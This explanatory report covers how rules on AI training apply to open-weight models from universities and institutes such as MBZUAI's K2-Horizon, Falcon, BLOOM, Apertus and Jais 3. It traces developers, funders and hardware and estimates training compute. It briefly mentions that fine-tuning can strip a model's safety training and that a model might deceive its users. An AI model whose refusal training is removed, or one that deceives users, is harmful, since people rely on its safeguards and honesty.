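# Open-weight models from universities and research institutes, and the enforcement of rules on AI training

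## Open-weight models, training rules and why the developer's identity matters

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep the weights private, while others publish them, which lets anyone with suitable computers run or change the model. Companies publish many of these open-weight models, but so do universities and public research institutes in several countries. Rules that lawmakers drafted with large companies in mind are poorly suited to releases from these institutions.

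On 3 September 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2-Horizon, a family of six language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, or weights. The university offered all six on Hugging Face, a platform for downloading models, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them (MBZUAI, 2026). If a regulator in Brussels or Washington has a rule about training, such as a duty to report large training runs or to test for dangerous abilities, the training is over by the time the regulator reads the announcement. The university may sell nothing in the regulator's territory, and other people have already downloaded the weights.

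The EU AI Act places duties on whoever supplies a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The US government is still deciding what rules to adopt. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a White House executive order on advanced AI, a policy blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, all from one week in June 2026.

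### Training, weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, when a model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does better. A language model is trained to guess the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that IFM's researchers trained their largest model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and then rewarded it for completing tasks. The first stage took most of the computing power. The final weights take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

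Much of the regulatory trouble arises because model weights are much harder to make than to copy. Copying a leading system takes only a long download, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Changing a model is also much cheaper than making one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a small set of examples, to alter how it behaves. The model trained from scratch is the base model, and the altered version is a derivative. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that someone can fine-tune a base model without knowing how it was developed and without the original developer knowing about it. So a rule that binds the original developer does not by itself control derivatives. Fine-tuning can also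 remove safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the cost and effort of this as "minimal", and cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

Developers differ in how much of a model they release to the public. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a paid connection. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else the developer publishes. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) places OpenAI and Anthropic in the closed group and some Chinese developers in the open-weight group, and describes K2-Horizon as more open than either. "Open source"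 is the more familiar term, but developers have applied it to so many partial releases that readers can no longer infer much from it.

For part of the autumn, K2-Horizon, the largest "fully open" release in the world, was only an open-weight release. MBZUAI's announcement described every model as fully open, training data included, but the early model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, offered only the final weights and said the data and training code would come later. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted the day after launch that the data were missing. By November the researchers could list 380 saved checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. Anyone who wants the data from the later training stages still has to regenerate them with IFM's code.

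The missing data mattered a good deal to scientists who wanted to reproduce the model, but less to a regulator worried about misuse, because the weights are what people need to run or modify a model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. This estimate is for the strongest open-weight models, which institutes do not necessarily make. IFM's largest model, for example, is capable but not at the frontier. On IFM's own figures, it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of tool use (65.3% against 64.8%) but far lower on frontier physics problems (8.6% against 22.9%).

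### Four kinds of training rule

A training rule is a legal duty or prohibition governing how a developer trains a model. Governments have adopted or considered roughly four kinds, and each would affect a research institute differently.

The first kind of rule applies above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. Engineers measure this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A stricter law could use the same measure to cap training outright. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for using computation: it tracks capability fairly well within a given type of model, officials can measure it, and small developers are exempt automatically because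 large runs are expensive. The exemption was meant to help start-ups, but it also covers most university laboratories.

Testing duties are the second kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares frameworks including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Under SB 53, a covered developer has to assess its model for potentially catastrophic capabilities, take steps against them and disclose its safety protocol. An institute could do all of that if it had the staff and wanted to. But an open-weight model is harder to test properly than a closed one, because the tester has to consider what the model could do after a malicious user has fine-tuned it.

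Rules about training data require a developer to disclose what went into the model, or forbid certain material. Wang and colleagues discuss a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that calls for disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets". They think the drafters had in mind narrower systems that learn from one identifiable dataset. A fully open developer has already disclosed far more than any closed company would, but it still could not name the owner of every web page in several terabytes of text.

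The remaining options are bans and licences, under which a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes pre-approvals for large training runs and "release gates", checks that a model must pass before its developer releases it. Something like a release gate may already exist in the United States. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing frontier releases on criteria it has not specified. The difference between permission to train and permission to release is large for open-weight models. A regulator who checks a closed model too late can still order changes to it, but a release gate for an open-weight model works only if it blocks the release before the weights are published.

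Whichever duty lawmakers choose, they also have to decide what triggers it, and the trigger can depend directly on who the developer is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose dropping compute thresholds and regulating large developers as organisations, much as American law regulates banks. Their illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger, because small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger ones by taking more time over each answer, and that regulators have too little expertise to oversee many developers. Both points are fair, but under their trigger an institute would be covered only if it spent as much as a very large company, however capable its model was.

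Wang and colleagues would instead regulate what people do with AI. Who trained the base model would then matter much less. For example, a bank that uses K2-Horizon to judge loan applications would be responsible for those judgements. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the worst risks, such as a model that deceives its users, arise during training, and that users have little chance of detecting them. If they are right, someone still has to examine the developer.

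### What centralised enforcement assumes

Under centralised enforcement, one regulator, or a few governments acting together, enforces training rules against developers everywhere. Belfield sketches one version, in which an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor national regimes. Such plans make assumptions about developers that reasonably described the leading American companies but hold to varying degrees for institutes.

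Visibility is the part of enforcement least affected when the developer is a university or research institute. Training at the frontier takes thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) identifies three properties that make such hardware governable: officials can detect it, deny people access to it, and count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that one company, NVIDIA, held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and that a relatively small number of data centres hosted much of the computing behind frontier models. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators came to rely on this, because they could watch who was buying the resources and predict roughly what would be produced. An institute training a 375-billion-parameter model also needs large-scale hardware. IFM used NVIDIA's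 H200 chips, the same sort of hardware a company would use, and later published its training logs, which is more than most companies would voluntarily show an inspector. But logs published after a model's release can only help a regulator investigate the training run, not stop it.

Another assumption is that there are few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States. Institutes add to that number, though probably not by much at the largest scale, given the cost of the chips. But Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and many of those are presumably fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. A central regulator could keep a file on every institute that trains large base models, but not on everyone who modifies them. A fully open release also discloses how the model was trained,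 so a newcomer that can get the chips needs less expertise to train a comparable base model.

Enforcement against companies relies heavily on financial penalties. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general seek damages from developers whose failures led to catastrophic harm, and any firm with customers in California would have had to take that seriously. An institute that gives its model away has less to lose, and fines don't affect prestige in the way they affect profits. Eric Xing, IFM's founder, told Reuters that the goal was "a reference point" for truly open releases, and MBZUAI wrote in its announcement of cementing the UAE's leadership in AI. Commercial pressure can still reach the institute, because it offers K2-Horizon as a commercial-style online service through partners that include Amazon's AWS, needs American-designed chips,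 and employs people in Silicon Valley and Paris. The assumption that financial penalties will influence a developer is therefore weaker here, but it still partly holds.

The assumption that a regulator can have a dangerous product withdrawn fails outright for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Özcan and colleagues both make this point. By contrast, a company can switch off a closed model or repair it overnight. Legal terms are a weak substitute. Some developers attach a behavioural-use licence, which forbids listed uses. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. K2-Horizon's licence, Apache 2.0, has no list of forbidden uses.

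Once published, model weights from a company such as Meta are just as hard to recall as a university's. A regulator that exempted universities would therefore leave a gap, and one that singled them out would miss most of the problem. The developer's identity does affect the pressure a regulator can apply before release, while prevention is still possible.

### Universities, state institutes, non-profits and companies

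That pressure depends on whom the developer answers to, and "academic" loosely covers several quite different kinds of organization. An institute release is an open-weight or fully open model from a university, a public research institute or a non-profit research group.

Universities answer to their governing boards and funders, and their researchers care about their standing among colleagues. Universities may therefore respond to release norms, which are developers' expectations, not backed by law, about what to check, disclose or withhold when publishing a model. Swiss public universities developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve examples of language systems, and Apertus is the only one that is not a company product.

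A state research institute carries out its government's policy more directly. One example is the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which made the Falcon models. A foreign regulator that acted against it would in effect be confronting the government of Abu Dhabi. Non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle depend on donors and grants and are subject to the ordinary law of the country where they are based. This makes it easier for that country to enforce its rules against them, but not for other countries.

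Databricks, a US company, developed Dolly, though lists of academic models often include it. The mistake is understandable because Databricks published the model openly, which people associate with universities, but a regulator who relied on such a list would apply the wrong rules to Dolly.

Developers do not always fit these categories. MBZUAI is a university, yet its announcement counts it among the UAE's "national institutions" and mentions a partnership to train 80,000 federal employees in AI. For an earlier model from the same institute, Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* reports a joint announcement by IFM, the Emirati technology group G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras. A university's name on a model does not always show who paid for the training or whose computers were used.

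## Establishing who trained a model, where, and on whose computers

A regulator who wants to influence a training run has to know which organisation to contact, and may need to know which building the computers are in. An institute's release can involve up to six countries: those of the institution that trained the model, the funder, the computers, the training data, any base model the developers started from, and the platform that hosts the weights.

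Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of document that developers write about their own models: the technical report, a long paper on how they built the model, and the model card, a shorter page that accompanies the weights on the hosting platform. Both exist mainly to help other engineers use or reproduce the work, so they tend to contain plenty of engineering detail but little about money or where the work was done.

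### Where to find each location

The title page of a model's paper normally names the institution that trained it, but may list several others. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists eight affiliations for thirteen authors, including Yale, Cambridge, an institute in Delhi and the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The contact address is a better guide to who was in charge. Pythia's belongs to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group whose online account also holds the code.

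Funders appear in the acknowledgements at the end of a report, or sometimes in a "Funded by" entry on the model card. These sources work well for universities, which depend on grants that they have to acknowledge. A state institute may have no grant to acknowledge, in which case government press releases are more useful.

Developers usually report the type of chip they used and how they connected the machines, because anyone repeating the work needs to know. They often leave out the machines' street address, which isn't needed for that purpose, and the name of the company that runs them.

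An investigator can usually look up datasets by name. It is harder to find out whether other AI models wrote some of the text. Developers call such text synthetic data and may describe it in a different chapter from the web pages and books.

Developers who started from someone else's weights generally acknowledge it. If they don't, an investigator can compare the two models' designs, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, but this can mislead. IFM's researchers copied the layer counts and widths of three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for three of their own, but *K2-Horizon* says they trained theirs from scratch. Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence, and anyone can do this with open-weight models.

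The hosting platform is easy to identify because investigators usually find the model there, but copies spread to other platforms. For example, OpenI, a Chinese platform connected with Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, hosts a copy of the code repository that Databricks published for Dolly.

### Falcon: a state institute on a rented cloud

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes three models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, and lists the team's only affiliation as the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The team was more international than this suggests, because several of its members had signed the paper on Falcon's main dataset, RefinedWeb, as staff of LightOn, an AI company in Paris.

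The evidence on funding comes from the Abu Dhabi Media Office, which describes TII as the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. The council's commercial arm, VentureOne, offered computing power to outsiders who proposed good uses for the 40-billion-parameter model. The government that paid for the base model was therefore willing to pay for some of its derivatives too.

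RefinedWeb contains 5 trillion tokens of filtered English web text from Common Crawl, an American non-profit's archive of the web. TII published 600 billion of those tokens, or 12%, so outsiders can inspect a decent sample of Falcon's training data, but they cannot check whether a particular page was in the rest.

TII, an Emirati government institute, trained Falcon on computers rented from AWS, the cloud business of the American company Amazon. This was the institute's largest training run, and it used up to 4,096 NVIDIA A100 chips. TII wrote its own training software to cope with the slow connections between them. It is less clear where the computers were. AWS opened data centres in the UAE in August 2022, four months before Falcon's training began, but a customer in Abu Dhabi can also rent machines in Virginia. Knowing which cloud company was used doesn't establish where a model was trained,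 but it does identify someone who could answer that question.

### Dolly and the models behind it

Dolly's history is harder to trace, because Databricks did not train its model from scratch. In February 2023 Meta gave academic researchers the weights of LLaMA, a set of language models that were good at continuing a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The next month a Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA on about 50,000 questions and answers to make Alpaca. Databricks' staff write in *Hello Dolly* (2023) that they were surprised such a small dataset made the model behave much like ChatGPT.

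The Stanford team had generated those questions and answers with one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca was therefore a university model with weights from one company and data from another. Stanford mainly contributed the training recipe, which turned out to be easy to copy.

Databricks first applied the recipe to GPT-J, an older model from EleutherAI. For Dolly 2.0, in April 2023, it changed both the base model and the training data, fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia on about 15,000 records that Databricks employees had written. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company asked all 5,000 of its staff to write dialogue, summaries and creative prose. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Free Dolly*, found this version much more interesting than the first and pointed out that its training examples no longer came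 from an OpenAI model.

It is a little odd to say that Databricks trained Dolly, because almost all of the model's knowledge of the world came from Pythia, the model Databricks started with. EleutherAI and its collaborators trained Pythia on 300 billion tokens. Databricks then trained it to respond to requests, using 15,000 records written by its employees. Even at 500 tokens a record, that is 7.5 million tokens, so Pythia's original training used 40,000 times as many.

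Biderman and colleagues explain that the text for that run was the Pile, a public collection of English datasets that EleutherAI had assembled. Stability AI, a London start-up, provided the computing, on A100 chips. A regulator who traced Dolly's training back to that run would reach a company that had no part in making Dolly. The fine-tuning is not much easier to locate, because Databricks used its own software platform, which runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

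Rules that bind whoever "trained" a model must specify which of these organizations they cover. Only Databricks chose to release Dolly. EleutherAI had made the larger training decisions, but it made them before Dolly existed and without knowing what Databricks would do.

### BLOOM and Apertus: public supercomputers

The computer used to train BLOOM (2022) is exceptionally well documented, but there was hardly an institution behind the model. BigScience, the collaboration that made it, brought together over a thousand researchers from many countries but was never a legal entity. The model card, which *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces, gives a Google Groups mailing list as the contact for questions.

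The acknowledgements in *BLOOM* (2022) name the computer, Jean Zay, and its owner, the French national computing agency GENCI. They also name IDRIS, the centre that operates it for the national research council, and give the number of the allocation under which BigScience received its computing time. The allocation number is about the most useful detail an investigator could find, because French officials could presumably use it to look up who applied for the time, what they promised to do with it and who approved the request.

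Funding is less fully documented. The card lists the French government, Hugging Face and the "organizations of contributors", with a further breakdown of these organisations to come. The paper gives part of that breakdown. France's national research agency funded several researchers, and the Dutch Research Council funded Oskar van der Wal, who also co-wrote the Pythia paper. Besides providing funding, Hugging Face stored the project's files throughout, supplied some of the computing for the smaller BLOOM models, and eventually hosted BLOOM.

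BLOOM's dataset, ROOTS, covers 46 human languages. EleutherAI's researchers considered it a good candidate for training Pythia, but BigScience had not yet made it public, so even other open-model developers could not examine BLOOM's data at the time.

Apertus, released in September 2025, is the simplest case. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, made it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on the centre's Alps machine in Lugano. The centre is a unit of ETH Zurich, so one of the developers owns the computer. Most of the funding was Swiss public money. The team trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on public data that excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages.

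A Swiss regulator could find nearly everyone important to the Apertus training run inside Switzerland. Only the NVIDIA-designed chips, the web pages and the hosting platform came from elsewhere.

### K2-Horizon and its missing address

It is easy to identify the institution behind K2-Horizon, but harder to tell where it did the work. MBZUAI (2025) launched IFM in May 2025 with a new laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, alongside others in Paris and Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* lists two contacts, Eric Xing, the university's president, and Hector Liu, whom MBZUAI identifies as director of the Silicon Valley laboratory. The contributors' list groups people by task, such as preparing data or building the training software, but doesn't say where they worked. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the model IFM's staff made in California, which American officials would probably like to know.

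The state is plainly involved, although the accounts are unclear. Xing's institute made an earlier model, K2 Think, with the technology group G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, praises that collaboration in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025) and links the model to the country's "national vision". He heads the emirate's council on AI and also chairs G42, which makes it hard to separate government backing from commercial backing.

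IFM's researchers trained all six K2-Horizon models from scratch, so there is no base model to trace. They had earlier built the first K2 Think from a Qwen model that Alibaba trained in China. Its successor used IFM's own base model, K2-V2, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes this successor as the institute's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model.

The word "sovereign" describes the weights of IFM's models more accurately than their training data, some of which was generated by other companies' models. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the team used a model from the French company Mistral to write about 950 billion words of questions and answers. For later training, they collected over 250 million mathematical problems and had one of Alibaba's models and one of OpenAI's open-weight models work through them. K2-Horizon relies even more heavily on synthetic data. It used about 10 trillion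 synthetic tokens, and the full text for four of its six models came to 22 trillion tokens. Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI are still not the developers of IFM's models, because those models contain none of their weights. But a rule requiring developers to name their data sources would need to specify whether another model counts as one.

The documentation of the computers is incomplete. IFM's researchers report that each server had two Intel processors and eight H200 chips, and they give the speed of the network between servers. They add that other users shared the machines and that the K2-V2 cluster had the same kind of server. They don't give a site, an operator or a total number of chips. The hardware section of *K2-V2* doesn't give a location either.

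Neither the model's backups nor the web address of its training logs shows where it was trained or on whose computers. The training software backed up finished checkpoints to Amazon's storage service, but servers anywhere with a good connection could have sent them. The logs sit at a web address belonging to CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, the logging service that IFM used, so the logs could have that address even if no CoreWeave data centre was involved in the training.

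A better lead is *MBZUAI* (2026), an August article by Core42, G42's cloud company. It credits Core42's cloud with training "Jais and K2" and places the NVIDIA machines entirely inside the UAE. But K2 is a series of models, the article appeared before K2-Horizon, and the chips it mentions are H100s, not H200s. TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, lists a Core42 machine in Abu Dhabi that also has H100s, and its Intel processor differs from the one in IFM's servers. That machine, at least as listed, did not train K2-Horizon. Core42 may well have newer machines in the UAE or abroad, as it also leases data-centre space in New York State.

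The location of the H200 cluster is undisclosed, including the country. Abu Dhabi is a reasonable guess, given who the partners are, but only a guess. The omission is strange because the release is otherwise so open. Anyone can read the training loss at each step of the largest model's run and see that engineers and software rewound the run to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during the first stage.

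### Jais 3: how a lineage grows

In November 2026, two months after K2-Horizon came out, IFM, the American chipmaker Cerebras and the Emirati company Inception42 released Jais 3, a set of six models for Arabic speakers. It was the first adaptation of K2-Horizon to another language. *Jais 3* (2026) clearly states that each model starts from the finished K2-Horizon model of the same size and keeps its design and vocabulary.

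The developers then trained each one on about 200 billion more tokens, mostly Arabic, before a shorter period of instruction and practice on tasks. For the largest model, this is a little over 1% of the text K2-Horizon had already been trained on. A quarter of the added text was itself K2-Horizon training data, which the team reused so that the model would keep its earlier skills, and another 15% was K2-Horizon data translated into Arabic.

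Other models also contributed. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, translated English conversations into Arabic dialects, and a Qwen model rewrote web pages in different styles. Natural Arabic web text and literature made up only 19% of the mixture because the supply ran out. Another 6% was Arabic books from partners that the data description does not name.

The name "Jais" does not indicate a model's origin. An earlier series of Jais models started from Meta's Llama 2, the developers trained Jais 2 from scratch, and Jais 3 starts from K2-Horizon. A regulator with a file on one Jais model would therefore know very little about the origin of the next.

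Asking a model who made it is not reliable either, because the answer depends heavily on how carefully somebody edited the training data. Before reusing K2-Horizon's chat data, the Jais team searched 13.7 million records for the names of other AI models and dropped the roughly 790,000 in which the assistant's replies contained one. An AI judge confirmed that in about 27,000 of these the assistant was identifying itself as another model, usually ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that IFM trained K2-Horizon on ChatGPT's output, since the replies could have come from a different model that had learned to call itself ChatGPT. The team also changed the base model's name to Jais 3 in 69,000 instructions.

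Jais 3 is slightly less open than K2-Horizon, the fully open model it derives from. IFM published K2-Horizon's pre-training data, but Jais 3's three developers released only samples of its data, along with their recipes. Someone who fine-tunes Jais 3 could publish nothing but weights. Each generation adds to the list of places where training took place, and each developer decides how many of those places to disclose.

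### The main cases compared

| Model | Institution | Funder | Computers | Data | Base model | Hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (2023) | TII, Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi government | Amazon's cloud; site unclear | Mainly RefinedWeb | None | Hugging Face |
| Dolly 2.0 (2023) | Databricks, US | Databricks | Databricks' platform; site unclear | About 15,000 staff-written records | Pythia | Hugging Face |
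| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, an international collaboration | French government, Hugging Face, contributors' employers | Jean Zay, France | ROOTS | None | Hugging Face |
| Apertus (2025) | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss supercomputing centre | Mostly Swiss public money | Alps, Lugano | Public data, mostly web pages | None | Hugging Face |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | IFM at MBZUAI: Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley, Paris | Abu Dhabi state backing; details unclear | H200 cluster; site undisclosed | Web text and about 10 trillion synthetic tokens | None | Hugging Face |
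| Jais 3 (2026) | IFM, Cerebras, Inception42 | Unclear | Unclear | Arabic text, translations, synthetic text, K2-Horizon data | K2-Horizon | Hugging Face |

The hosting column is the only one that doesn't vary. The computers differ least in who designed their chips, as NVIDIA designed those for Falcon, Pythia, BLOOM, Apertus and K2-Horizon. Institutions and funders vary the most, and a training rule would normally address them.

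### China, the United States and Qatar

Some Chinese institutes have trained models without NVIDIA chips. In 2021 Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory trained a large language model, PanGu-Alpha, on about 2,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese institutes could still use training data from abroad. Biderman and colleagues list WuDao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading Chinese institute, among the models trained on the Pile, a collection from EleutherAI. Another institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, publishes the InternLM series of open-weight models.

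The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, trained versions of its first OLMo model, released in 2024, on two clusters. One was LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that uses AMD chips. The other belonged to MosaicML, which Databricks had bought in 2023. An American regulator could easily have written to Ai2, but would have needed Finnish help to inspect LUMI.

Qatar's national project, Fanar, comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of a university in Doha. The institute's researchers trained one of the first Fanar models from scratch and made another, Fanar Prime, by training Google's Gemma 2 further on Arabic and English text. Google had therefore finished the expensive part of Fanar Prime's training before the Qatari team began.

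## Measuring an institute's model against compute thresholds

A regulator that knows who trained a model must still work out whether the training used enough computation for a rule to apply. Three thresholds matter most. The European Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The rescinded American reporting rule started at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the lower European threshold.

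Few institutes publish a model's total training FLOP, but most publish its parameter count and number of training tokens, which are enough to estimate the total.

### Six operations per parameter per token

Each time a model guesses a token in training, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. So, roughly:

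training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for models that use all their parameters on every token, and allow a developer's estimate to be off by up to 30%.

Training Pythia-12B, the model behind Dolly, took about 6 × 12 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The same calculation applies to the other cases.

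| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4% |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
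| K2-Horizon, 375B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
| K2-Horizon, 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% |

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its place in this table. BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters as Apertus-70B but took about a sixteenth as much computation to train, because its developers used far less text.

Apertus is the best case for checking the formula because its developers published their own compute total. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version, which is 7% above the simple estimate and well within the Commission's margin.

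Only Pythia falls below 10^23 FLOP. The Commission chose that threshold with academic models like Pythia in mind. It had first proposed a different threshold, then dropped several examples below 10^23 FLOP because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. But institutes' models have grown, and 10^23 FLOP is no longer a high threshold. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above it when the guidelines came out.

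None of the models in the table reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The closest well-documented institute release is probably the October 2026 update to Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 1.5 million further GPU-hours of training for the 70-billion-parameter model, on top of roughly 6 million for the original. If each hour did the same amount of computation, the total is about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding some later stages. With a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

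Companies passed that threshold years ago. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Both are outsiders' guesses, since neither company published a figure. Institutes' models are smaller, and their training compute is much easier to measure.

### Why the smaller K2-Horizon model used more

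K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model took twice as much computation to train as the 375-billion-parameter flagship, partly because the flagship is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the flagship's layers contain 192 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one that is always in use. For each token, the model selects eight of the 192, so it uses only about 6% of its parameters at a time. The 32-billion-parameter model is dense, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. It therefore did about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, and IFM's researchers also trained it on about 1.45 times as many tokens.

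An official who mistakenly used the flagship's full parameter count in the formula would get 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and sixteen times the better estimate.

### Estimating from chip-hours

The Commission also accepts a calculation based on the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved in practice, called utilisation. A regulator or cloud provider that can see the chips but not the model would have to use this method, and utilisation is the number it is least likely to know.

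In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an NVIDIA H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation. The chips that trained Apertus have the same top speed. Under those assumptions, Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours come to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold. The developers' compute figure implies that utilisation was closer to 32%.

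The error would be larger for the flagship version of Jais 3, the Arabic model that IFM and its partners built on K2-Horizon. *Jais 3* reports 76,900 GPU-hours for the main stage of its extra training. Compared with the 6ND estimate, this implies a utilisation of about 10%, so an outsider who assumed 50% would overestimate the computation fivefold. If IFM trained K2-Horizon's flagship at the same pace, it needed about 5.8 million GPU-hours. That is nearly as many as Apertus-70B, for a third of Apertus-70B's FLOP, and the two runs would have used similar amounts of electricity.

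Developers don't all count operations the same way. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B at 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission lists an unnamed model with the same number of parameters and the same 36 trillion training tokens at 1.3 × 10^23, twice as much, possibly because the researchers counted a multiplication and the addition after it as a single operation. The Commission's threshold for general-purpose models lies between the two figures.

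### What else must be counted

The figures in the table cover only pre-training, the first and longest stage. The Commission uses the cumulative total to decide whether a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. That total also includes later training and, in some cases, the computation used to generate synthetic data. Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs were used to train theirs.

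Most of the later training stages add little compute for K2-Horizon. Mid-training, *K2-Horizon*'s term for training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, brings the flagship's total to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the 32-billion-parameter model's to 4.6 × 10^24. A final round of training on example tasks, which uses 330 billion tokens for the flagship, adds 2%.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards the model for completing tasks, is harder to estimate because the researchers don't give a token count. They trained five specialist versions of the flagship, partly in parallel, then merged them. This took 4.7 days, compared with 8.6 days for the round on example tasks. Even if each specialist had used as much hardware as that round for all 4.7 days, reinforcement learning would add only about 5%.

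The 6ND formula leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with the ones before it. For the 8,000-token passages used in pre-training, this adds about 13% to what the formula counts. For passages of 512,000 tokens, the longest that IFM used, it could be eight times as much as the formula counts. Passages of that length made up less than 4% of the flagship's training tokens, which limits the error in the estimate.

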